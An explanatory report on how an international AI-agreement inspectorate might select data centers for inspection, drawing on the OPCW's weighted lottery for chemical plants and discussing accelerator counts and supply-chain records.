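# Choosing which AI facilities to inspect: risk indicators, random selection and their limits

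## Why must inspectors choose among AI facilities, and what could they choose by?

Developers train and run the most capable AI systems on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as data-center GPUs. One system can occupy thousands of these chips for months, so the work happens in large data centers that need a lot of power and cooling. Few companies can make advanced accelerators, and a building full of them is hard to move or to hide completely. The main proposals for an international agreement on AI therefore focus on the hardware. Governments would accept limits on what their data centers may contain or do, and an inspectorate would choose sites and send inspectors to check that governments kept to those limits.

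An inspectorate with limited staff cannot watch every facility, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to inspect. Inspectors of chemical plants and nuclear facilities have used such rules for decades. Designers of AI agreements have written a great deal about what inspectors might do at a facility, but much less about how to choose which facilities to visit.

### What an agreement could limit, and what an inspector could check

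Researchers differ by a factor of a hundred or more on how large a site has to be before it matters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers only uses of thousands of accelerators over several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It would allow no cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia accelerator) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit into two ordinary servers.

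*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides the limits into two kinds. An agreement might restrict data centers, for example by capping their total computing capacity, so that an oversized or unreported cluster would be a violation. It might also restrict training runs, by capping the computation used to train one model or by requiring a licence. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so their ban would have covered it.

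An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at its peak. If training software gets half of that, sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers, need about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A thousand H100s reach 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over three weeks. Two servers in an office could therefore break the rule on monitored training in weeks, but a banned run would require either a data center or years of running time.

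Inside a data center, according to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors could compare the serial identifiers on the accelerators with the declared inventory, add up the site's computing power, look for signs of tampering, and examine records of large training runs. Counting accelerators is easier than finding out what they have been computing. For that, inspectors would probably need hardware that keeps trustworthy activity logs, and an operator might doctor the logs.

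*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, reaches a similar judgement by different reasoning. It rates rules on data-center computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort, including installing special verification hardware. An inspectorate that started work now would be much better at detecting excess accelerators than forbidden uses of permitted ones, and it makes sense to choose sites with that in mind.

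### Two different decisions

A declared site is a facility that its operator or government has reported under the agreement. An undeclared site is one that should have been reported but was not. Choosing which declared sites to inspect is a different problem from deciding whether to pursue a suspected undeclared one.

The inspectorate has a list of declared sites. It can schedule routine inspections, which are periodic visits that imply no accusation, but it must choose which sites to visit each year. An operator might violate the rules at a declared site by leaving a hall of accelerators unreported or by carrying out an unlicensed training run on reported ones. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for checks that declared computing is what the operator claims and that the operator has accounted for all use of the known data centers.

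Nobody has a list of undeclared sites, so inspections of them have to start from a suspicion, raised for example by a satellite image or an employee. Somebody then has to decide whether the suspicion is strong enough to justify asking for entry. This is usually done through a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of a violation. Wasil and colleagues model this on the short-notice inspections available to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. A false alarm does more harm here than in a routine programme because the visit amounts to a public accusation.

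Random selection can therefore help with only one of these decisions, choosing among declared sites, because undeclared sites are not on the list inspectors draw from. Routine visits can still help the search for hidden sites indirectly. If an operator declared 10,000 accelerators and inspectors count 8,000 (an invented example), the missing 2,000 may be running somewhere else.

### How scarce inspections would be

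In 2015 the OPCW had a budget for 169 inspections at the largest category of commercial chemical plants, which had 4,278 eligible sites. At that rate, inspecting every site once would take about 25 years. The OPCW picks each year's sites by a lottery in which some have higher chances than others.

Civilian nuclear facilities seem to be checked far more often. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of past arms control treaties by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, published by Uppsala University. That averages a little over two activities per facility, though an activity need not be a full inspection. The agency also relies on cameras and seals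 that stay in place between visits. Its limited resources mostly force it to choose how often to visit and how closely to look. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for just 18 on-site inspections a year, though its inspectors only had to count warheads and delivery vehicles.

There is no official count of the world's large AI sites to compare with these figures, because no international agreement requires governments to declare them. Any count would depend heavily on the size threshold. A threshold of 16 H100s would include universities and small cloud companies, probably thousands of sites, while a threshold of several thousand accelerators would produce a much shorter list. If that list had 300 sites, for example, 169 inspections a year would cover it roughly every other year, and choosing among the sites would be a modest problem. But if Harack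 and colleagues are right to plan for developers who can spread training across many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, the list has to include small sites, and the chemical ratio becomes the better guide.

Inspectors would also be in short supply. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. An AI inspectorate would need people whom the industry also wants to hire, so it might have trouble filling its posts even with a generous budget.

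### What the proposals say about choosing

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to verify an agreement and three ways to organise visits: periodic inspections, continuous monitoring with inspectors permanently on site, and challenge inspections. They don't say how to divide periodic inspections among sites or how much suspicion should trigger a challenge inspection. They mention that the IAEA uses satellite images to plan its inspections, which hints at targeting (giving sites that look riskier a higher chance of inspection).

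Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition of states gather existing accelerators into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access. If inspectors are always present, nobody has to choose which declared sites to visit each year, but this would require a large permanent staff, at least until tamper-resistant monitoring devices can take over some of the work. Inspectors would still have to choose among suspected hidden sites. The plan includes challenge inspections as one of several ways to locate accelerators, along with supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence and whistleblowers, but Scher and colleagues do not rank the resulting leads in the main text.

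Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside the accelerators, devices that tap the network between them, sensors that record measurements such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A programme of site visits is not one of the six, and satellite images count only as a supplement. If the technical layers worked, inspectors would travel mainly to install and check equipment. But Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the on-chip and off-chip devices until research makes substantial progress. Until then, verification would have to rely on the personnel-based layers and whatever visits states agree to.

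Andersson Sundén and colleagues come closest to proposing a selection rule. They would rely primarily on continuous monitoring and send inspectors after an anomaly in the monitoring data, at a member state's request, or on a routine visit to a "top-tier" facility. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make the accusation. The outline is sensible, but they do not define the top tier, and they leave the calibration of the automatic triggers to future work. Smaller declared sites would apparently be inspected only if something looked wrong, which would make them attractive places to break the rules for anyone able to keep the monitoring data looking normal.

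### The position in December 2026

No international agreement appears to give inspectors a right to enter AI data centers. The most prominent diplomatic effort is a dialogue between the United States and China on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (Business Standard, 2026) describes the plans that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. The two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, but the plans did not include inspections.

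The meeting seems to have added little that an inspectorate could use. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weaker source, reports that they agreed on unspecified minimum guardrails. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and will not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, and that would surely include an international inspectorate.

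In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor, and none of the four layers gives public authorities a right of entry.

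The accord shows why it helps to distinguish the power to examine a model from the power to enter a site. A law may grant either one alone. An evaluator can test a model over a network connection without learning which building houses the accelerators, and an inspector can count the accelerators at a site without querying a model. Testing a declared model will not reveal an unreported cluster, however good the tests are. Even a national law that did grant entry would apply only within that country, so an international inspectorate depends on the consent of each host state.

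### What an inspectorate could choose by

If states did consent, inspectors could choose sites by indicators, which are observable facts about a site that raise or lower the suspicion of a violation. States can observe many of these without anyone's permission through what arms controllers call national technical means, a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to cover power consumption, customs records, financial transactions and whistleblowers. One indicator would be a surge of accelerator imports into a region, far beyond what its declared sites need. Each indicator has a known weakness. For example, buyers can hide behind shell companies, and an operator can hide a data center's heat by pumping it into a lake.

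To compensate for weak sources, the IAEA compares what states report with what its inspectors find and what it learns from other material such as news and trade data. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how easily each tool would carry over to AI. She finds that independent researchers could build a database of public information on AI right away, but that getting detailed hardware inventories from data centers would require a central body with the power to demand them. A new AI inspectorate would therefore probably start with outside indicators and get reliable declarations only later.

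There are two pure rules for choosing which sites to visit. Under ranking by risk, the inspectorate scores every declared site and inspects them from the highest score down until the money runs out. The aim is to find violations, so the natural measure of success is the hit rate, the share of inspections that find one. The rule is only as good as the indicators used for scoring. Its weakness is that an operator who is sure a site will score low can also be sure it won't be inspected.

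Pure random selection ignores risk indicators and gives every eligible site the same chance of inspection. Its first purpose is to deter every operator. An operator who would gain G by cheating and lose L if caught has a reason to comply when p × L is greater than G, where p is the chance of getting caught. If the OPCW's 169 inspections had been spread over the 4,278 sites with equal chances, and inspectors never missed anything, p would have been about 4% a year. The loss would then have to be more than 25 times the gain. A site that cheated for five years would have about an 18% chance of being visited at least once. Inspections at this rate would provide some deterrence, but it would be weak unless the penalties were very large.

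Giving every site an equal chance of inspection also lets an inspectorate measure compliance. A random sample can put an upper limit on the base rate, which is the share of all sites in violation before any indicator is considered. In the illustration, if 169 randomly chosen visits found no violations, the inspectorate could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 75 of the 4,278 sites were in violation. The hit rate among top-ranked sites doesn't provide such a limit for the rest. For AI, though, a limit of 75 may offer little reassurance, because a single hidden training run could be the violation that the agreement exists to prevent.

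Random selection also has political advantages. No operator can complain that the inspectorate singled it out, and the inspectorate can hold the draw in public without revealing any intelligence. But if every eligible site has the same chance of being drawn, a country that hosts half of them should expect half of the inspections, and its government may consider that unfair.

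## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention choose commercial sites by lottery?

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves almost all commercial chemistry legal, so its inspectors visit ordinary factories to check that nobody is making weapons there. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no use outside weapons, Schedule 2 chemicals have small-scale legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals have large-scale ones. Thousands of other plants make organic chemicals that are on none of the lists, but some of their equipment could also make ingredients for weapons. The treaty calls these plants "other chemical production facilities", or OCPFs. The OPCW chooses which OCPFs to inspect by weighted lottery.

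### The plants in the lottery

A government must declare an OCPF site if it made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of any one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Those elements matter because many chemical weapons contain them. For example, sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

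For 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 4,441 OCPF sites open to inspection in 80 countries, or 88% of all the industrial sites its inspectors could visit. That year they visited 39% of Schedule 1 facilities and 18% of Schedule 2 sites, but only 3% of Schedule 3 sites and 3% of OCPFs. Much of the targeting therefore happens before the lottery, when the treaty sorts plants by the chemicals they handle.

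The treaty requires the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, to select OCPF sites at random, weighted by three factors: a fair geographical spread of inspections, the information the Secretariat holds about a site's characteristics and activities, and proposals by member states. Sengupta and Hassan quote this passage in *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The states have not agreed on how their proposals should count, so the Secretariat uses only the first two factors. It still describes its method as interim.

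The formula has changed several times. Gulay and Forman, two OPCW officials, explain in their 2015 presentation *Data Analytics and the CWC* that inspections of OCPFs began in 2000. From 2002 the Secretariat drew a country first, with each country equally likely, and then a site within it. On average, a plant in a country with two sites was therefore 100 times as likely to be drawn as a plant in a country with 200. Since 2008 the Secretariat has drawn sites directly. The current rules, which come from the OPCW's 2011 *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (S/962/2011), have applied since January 2012.

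### The relevance score

The Secretariat gives each site a score called A15, which estimates how relevant the site is to the purposes of the treaty:

A15 = N<sup>1.5</sup> × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | The number of plants |
| M | Yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
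| G | Type of product, by product group code | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 7 if at least one plant makes them; otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years since, divided by 10 |

A hypothetical site has four plants (N = 4), medium production (M = 3), products in the top group (G = 7), a plant that makes phosphorus chemicals (P = 7) and no inspection in the past ten years (A = 1). Four to the power of 1.5 is 8, so the score is 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. A site with every factor at 1 scores 1. If inspectors had visited the first site last year, A would be 0.1 and the score would be about 118.

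The Secretariat treats a score of 100 or more as high relevance, 10 to 100 as medium and anything under 10 as low. A site with a single plant can reach the high group only if M, G and P are all at their maximum, which gives 147. The production factor falls back to 1 for the largest sites. The OPCW's document doesn't explain why, but the largest plants often make bulk chemicals in dedicated equipment, which would be hard to convert to weapons work.

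A15 replaced A14, a score the Secretariat had developed in 2000. Only the G factor changed. The Secretariat reassigned the product groups so that the score would better match the relevance inspectors had observed at plants. It could hardly have used violations to tune the score, because 521 OCPF inspections between April 2000 and December 2007 detected none, according to Sengupta and Hassan. Nobody can therefore say whether cheating is more likely at a site that scores 1,176 than at one that scores 1. The score rests on a judgement that cheating at a high-scoring site would be easier or would matter more.

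### From scores to chances

The Secretariat sorts sites into pools rather than simply inspecting those with the highest scores. Within each country, it divides the sites that have never had an OCPF inspection into thirds by score. The top third goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. The Secretariat then merges all countries' pools into one worldwide pool A, one pool B and one pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into a fourth pool, D.

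The Secretariat first reserves some of the year's inspections for repeat visits to sites in pool D. It assigns 85% of the remaining inspections to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. In 2015, according to Gulay and Forman, it reserved 34 of its 169 OCPF inspections, or 20%, for repeat visits. That left 135 first visits, of which about 115 would have gone to pool A, 13 to pool B and 7 to pool C. Because these three pools are roughly equal in size, a site in pool A is about 17 times as likely to be selected as a site in pool C. Even so, no declared site above the inspection threshold can rule out an inspection. The OPCW describes the split as a balance between targeting and deterrence.

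The thirds are relative to each country, so a site's pool depends on the other sites in that country. If a country has two uninspected sites, the higher-scoring one goes into pool A, even if its score is very low. The same site might be in pool C in a country with a large and varied chemical industry.

Within a pool, each site's chance is the average of a geographic probability and a technical one. The geographic part starts by giving each country points:

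geographic points = 1 + ½√(number of the country's sites in the pool)

A country with 100 sites in the pool gets 1 + 5 = 6 points, and a country with four sites gets 1 + 1 = 2. The first country has 25 times as many sites but only three times as many points. Each country's share of all the points is its geographic probability, which the Secretariat divides equally among the country's sites.

The technical part works in the same way but with scores:

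technical points = 1 + ½√(sum of the A15 scores of the country's sites in the pool)

Each country's share of the points again becomes a probability. This time the Secretariat divides that probability among the country's sites in proportion to their scores, so a site with twice the score of another in the same country gets twice the probability.

A hypothetical pool of two countries shows how the parts combine. The large country has 100 sites with an average score of 100, for a total of 10,000. The small country has four sites that score 9 each, for a total of 36. The large country gets 6 of the 8 geographic points (75%) and 51 of the 55 technical points (93%). Averaging these percentages gives it an 84% chance of providing the site in any one draw.

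| Site in the invented pool | A15 score | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|
| Large country, top site | 1,176 | 5.8% |
| Large country, average site | 100 | 0.8% |
| Large country, weak site | 20 | 0.5% |
| Small country, any site | 9 | 4.0% |

The top site in the large country scores 59 times as high as the weak site but is only about 12 times as likely to be drawn. Each site in the small country scores less than half as high as that weak site, yet is more than eight times as likely to be drawn. Real pools contain more countries, so the percentages would be smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.

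The statisticians Sengupta and Hassan tested how well the square-root rule works for catching cheats. They looked for the rule that would detect a violation in the most countries, reasoning that one violation is enough to justify closer attention to a country. They used the numbers of sites that 77 countries had declared by the end of 2006. In one scenario, inspectors would catch an average of 0.978 violating countries a year under the OPCW's rule and 0.982 under the best possible rule. Under the simpler alternatives they tested, the average ranged from 0.949 to 0.979.

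The OPCW's rule and some rather different rules are therefore all close to the best available by this measure. The test also considers only geography and assumes that an inspection is equally likely to detect a violation at every site in every country. Sengupta and Hassan say they assumed this for "mathematical simplicity as well as political correctness". If inspectors had good reason to think that one country was more likely to cheat, the best rule could be very different.

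### The caps

The treaty also limits each OCPF site to two inspections a year. Each country has a combined yearly limit for Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections, which is three plus 5% of the number of such sites it has declared, or 20 if that is lower. A country with four sites can receive three inspections a year, and a country with 100 sites can receive eight. The ceiling of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards, so a country with 1,000 sites can have at most 2% of them inspected in a year.

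When a country reaches its cap, the Secretariat gives the surplus inspections to other countries in the order of the draw. This reallocation happened in 2022. In the OPCW's figures for that year, the number of eligible sites in a country and the number that the lottery picked there had a correlation of 0.98. After the Secretariat applied the caps, the correlation fell to 0.89.

Under guidelines that member states approved in 2011, the Secretariat should also carry out inspections each year in at least half, and preferably 60%, of the countries with inspectable industrial sites. The plan for 2022 covered 42 of 79 countries, or 53%. To prepare the draw, staff check the declarations and run several simulations. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection.

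### How well the lottery has targeted

In 2011 the Secretariat expected 54% of OCPF inspections under the new rules to go to high-relevance sites. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2014) shows that the actual share was 50% in 2012 and 45% in 2013. The Secretariat attributed the shortfall to chance and to the country caps, which had moved some inspections to lower-scoring sites in other countries.

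The share later fell further. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), high-relevance sites were 22% of eligible sites in 2022 and received 40% of planned inspections. Of the 162 inspections planned, pure random selection would have assigned about 36 to high-relevance sites, and the lottery assigned about 65. That is a real gain, but well short of what the Secretariat expected in 2011.

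These figures describe planned inspections, and fewer took place. The OPCW budgeted for only 110 OCPF inspections in 2022, but the Secretariat analysed a full plan of 162 to get a fairer picture of the method. In 2021, during the pandemic, inspectors visited only 38 of 162 planned sites, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022).

The comparison with 54% is also a little unfair to the method, because the Secretariat based that forecast on the declarations of July 2011. Every first inspection since then has moved a site out of pools A, B and C and into the pool for repeat visits. As most first inspections go to pool A, the number of uninspected sites with the highest priority gradually falls. The Secretariat has since run new simulations using declarations from 2017.

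Nearly all of the targeting seems to come from dividing sites into pools. In 2022 the median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C. The Secretariat found that within each pool, a site's score had little or no effect on whether it was selected. In pool A, high-relevance sites made up 37% of the eligible sites and 42% of those selected. Low-relevance sites were even more overrepresented, at 14% of the eligible sites and 25% of those selected, while medium-relevance sites were underrepresented, at 49% and 33%.

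The Secretariat does not derive this result, but the formula explains much of it. Half of a site's chance of selection is geographic and does not depend on its score. The other half does, but the square root limits how much a country gains from having many high-scoring sites. In the invented pool, one point of A15 is worth about 22 times as much in the small country as in the large one. A low-scoring site in a country with few sites can therefore easily have a higher chance of selection than a medium-scoring site in a country with many. In large countries, only sites with very high scores overcome this disadvantage, which fits the pattern in pool A, where the low and high groups both gained at the expense of the middle. The caps probably added to the effect by moving inspections out of the countries with the most sites.

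Most countries are also running out of uninspected sites for the lottery to select. By 2022 three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites had few or no uninspected OCPFs left, and the Secretariat expected another 15 countries to reach that point within a few years. That would leave four or five countries with large numbers of uninspected sites. Five countries at the maximum cap could receive at most 100 inspections a year, and some of those would be Schedule 3 visits. The Secretariat will increasingly have to rely on repeat visits, and it has no relevance pools for them.

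The 2023 performance report appears to be the latest public one. The OPCW's annual report shows that member states were still discussing the performance of OCPF selection in 2024, but it doesn't break the inspections down by relevance.

The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections of all types each year from 2015 to 2019. The total fell to about 80 during the pandemic and had recovered to 200 by 2024. The annual report lists 137 of those as OCPF inspections, and at that rate, inspecting each of the 4,441 sites once would take about 32 years. The OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025) gives a slightly different breakdown, with 130 OCPF inspections and seven more at Schedule 2 sites.

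The budget the OPCW (2025) adopted allows 210 industrial inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. In its statement to the conference of member states, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India urged the Secretariat to make sure it carries out all 241.

The inspections of 2024 recorded no "uncertainties", although 11 of the 200 raised issues that needed further attention. The most common result, after 108 inspections, was a recommendation that the country provide further information in its declarations. Because of errors in declarations, three OCPF visits went to sites that were not open to inspection. A lottery that draws on declared data will waste some visits in this way, but it also lets the inspectorate regularly check whether the data are reliable.

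### What an AI version could look like

An AI inspectorate could build a score with the same structure from declared facts about each data center. The example below uses invented values that no inspectorate has tested.

| Factor | AI counterpart | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Separate clusters of accelerators on the site | The number of clusters |
| M | Total declared computing power | 1 below the equivalent of 1,000 H100s; 3 at or above it |
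| G | Main declared use | 1 for work such as weather modelling; 3 for serving finished models or renting out capacity; 7 for training large models |
| P | Network between accelerators | 7 if at least 1,000 accelerators can work on one training run; otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past two years; otherwise the number of years since, divided by 2 |

A training campus with four large clusters, a fast network and no previous inspection would score 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176, the same as the chemical site above. If inspectors had visited the campus six months earlier, its score would be 294. A university with one cluster of 200 accelerators for weather modelling would score 1.

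N keeps its original purpose, since an operator with more clusters has more places to hide an unreported run. M should no longer fall at the top of the range, because a very large data center is the best place to train a very large model, whereas a very large chemical plant may be a poor place to make weapons. The threshold of 1,000 H100s is roughly where a run that Scher and colleagues would ban starts to take weeks rather than months.

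P is probably the best match. A plant that already makes phosphorus chemicals has some of the equipment and skills that a weapons maker needs, whatever it makes today. Similarly, a fast network makes a site suitable for large training runs even if the operator uses it for something else. Network speed would become a less useful factor if developers learned to train efficiently across many distant sites.

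G is the weakest match for AI facilities. Converting a chemical plant to a different product can take considerable work, but an operator can switch accelerators from serving a model to training one by changing the software. A declaration of last year's main use would therefore be weak evidence of what the site is doing this month. The operator also supplies the declaration, and has a strong reason to describe training as something else if G can multiply the site's score by seven. An inspectorate might do better to give G a much narrower range and rely more on M and P, which inspectors can check by looking at the hardware.

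The ten-year look-back period in factor A would also be far too long for AI. Operators can install thousands of new accelerators within months, so an inspection's findings soon go out of date. Two years is a rough guess at a better length, and even that may be too long for sites that are still growing.

The OPCW's experience suggests that an AI inspectorate should concentrate on designing its pools. Chemical plants were divided into three pools with very different inspection rates, and a plant's chance of inspection depended mostly on its pool and little on its exact score within it. An inspectorate could sort data centers into three pools by computing power and network alone, avoiding long arguments over whether a factor should be worth five or seven. If it also wanted exact scores to matter, it would have to stop geography from outweighing them, for example by first setting the number of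 inspections for each country and then drawing sites within the country by score.

The OPCW's caps would be much harder to copy. If there were 300 declared AI sites, with 150 in one country, 60 in another and three in each of 30 more (invented figures), the chemical caps would allow ten inspections a year in the largest country, six in the second largest and three in each of the others. The inspectorate could carry out at most 106 inspections a year, and 90 of them would be in the 30 countries that together had only 30% of the sites. The caps suit an industry spread over 80 countries. An agreement aimed mainly at a few countries with very large data centers would need much higher limits for those countries, and they might not accept them.

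The lottery also covers only declared sites, and even a site that is declared late can be left out of the draw. Inspectors can reach a hidden site only if a member state requests a challenge inspection, and none did in 2024.

Even for declared sites, the score measures how useful a site would be to a cheat, and none of its factors reflects evidence of cheating. A compliant training campus would score 1,176 every year. A smaller site that had bought far more accelerators than it declared would keep its low score, because the formula doesn't include purchase records.

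Adding such a factor would be sensible but difficult, because honest declarations often don't match. The OPCW compares exporting and importing countries' declarations of trade in Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. For 2023, countries declared 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, and the two sides' figures didn't match for 567 (70%) of them. If every mismatch raised a site's score, most of this trade would look suspicious.

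## What do accelerator counts and supply-chain records reveal together?

A declared accelerator count shows how much harm an operator could do by breaking the rules, but not whether it is breaking them. The count may also be false, but inspectors can check it against suppliers' records. A company that bought far more accelerators than it declares may be hiding some. The OPCW's relevance score doesn't use this kind of evidence.

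### What a declared count measures

A useful declaration gives the number of accelerators at a site, their models and their total computing power. Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so researchers use the models to convert counts into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses the same method to convert 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, into 126 H100-equivalents.

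A declaration of 10,000 accelerators could therefore mean about 3,150 H100-equivalents or 23,000, depending on the model. An operator could report the right number of chips and still hide most of their computing power by naming an older model, so inspectors would have to check models as well as numbers. Even H100-equivalents are only a rough guide to what a site can train, because memory and networking also matter. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure but cautions against relying on operations per second alone.

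Total computing power mostly determines how quickly a site could do something forbidden. A site with 1,000 H100s would take just over three weeks to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and a site with 100,000 would take less than six hours. Inspectors have good reason to visit the larger site more often, because a violation there could be over before anyone noticed.

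But a site's size is weak evidence of whether its operator will cheat. Large sites may even be worse places to cheat, because they have more employees who could report a violation and they leave more traces in public records.

### From the chip maker to the scrapyard

An accelerator passes through several companies before anyone uses it, and most of them keep records for their own business reasons.

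| Step | Main records | Who holds them | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chips produced, packaged and tested | The factory, its suppliers and the chip's designer | The final user |
| Server builder | Chips received and servers shipped | Companies such as Super Micro and Dell | Where the buyer sends the servers next |
| Distributor | Invoices, shipping papers and customs declarations | Sellers and customs agencies | Mislabelled goods and the exact type of chip |
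| Operator | Equipment registers and installation records | The operator | Chips the operator leaves out |
| Resale | Contracts and payments | Buyer and seller | Sales that neither side reports |
| Retirement | Scrap or destruction certificates | The operator and the recycler | Working chips that the operator writes off as scrap |

The records are best at the start of the chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier accelerators need. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. An inspectorate could compare these suppliers' figures with the chip designer's. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* already breaks accelerators down into memory, packaging and logic. If memory makers had supplied enough for 1.1 million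 accelerators but the designer reported only 1 million (invented figures), the inspectorate could ask about the other 100,000.

However, the customer named in a factory's records may not be who ends up with the chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that TSMC was under investigation in 2025 for its role in making chips for the Chinese company Huawei (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). The inspectorate would also need records from China's own factories, though these make only a small part of the total for now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

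Nvidia's sales figures record transactions one or more steps before the chips reach the data center. Chip vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server builder. After final delivery, a cluster can take weeks or months to start running. Any comparison with an operator's declaration has to allow for these delays.

The largest known smuggling case concerns servers that were allegedly diverted after leaving their builder. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Super Micro, a large American maker of AI servers. Prosecutors allege that they conspired to smuggle advanced chips to Chinese customers, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). The case involves $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a front company,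 according to Epoch AI. According to the indictment, this buyer had no capacity to store or use that many servers. An inspectorate could check any buyer for the same mismatch by comparing its purchases with its available floor space and electricity.

Further along the supply chain, smugglers use shell companies and false labels. Grunewald and Fist report that some sellers relabelled shipments as tea or toys. Even accurate labels don't help much, because customs codes are too broad to separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and computers, as World Trade Atlas notes. Governments can ask for more detail. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025).

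A single check on delivery may not be enough to rule out diversion. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI lists all 2,400 as diverted and resold.

Records of resale and retirement are much weaker. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly could not investigate freely inside China. Grunewald and Fist propose requiring companies to notify the BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. That would cover resale abroad but not retirement. There appears to be no public count of retired accelerators, so an inspectorate would have to take the operator's word or demand proof of destruction.

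### Calculating an unexplained gap

The inspectorate reconciles the records by taking the number of accelerators shipped and subtracting those the operator declares and those otherwise accounted for. The remainder is the unexplained gap. The figures below are invented.

| Item | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Shipped to the site, according to suppliers | 52,000 |
| Declared as installed | −45,000 |
| Retired | −2,000 |
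| In transit | −1,500 |
| Spares | −500 |
| **Unexplained gap** | **3,000** |

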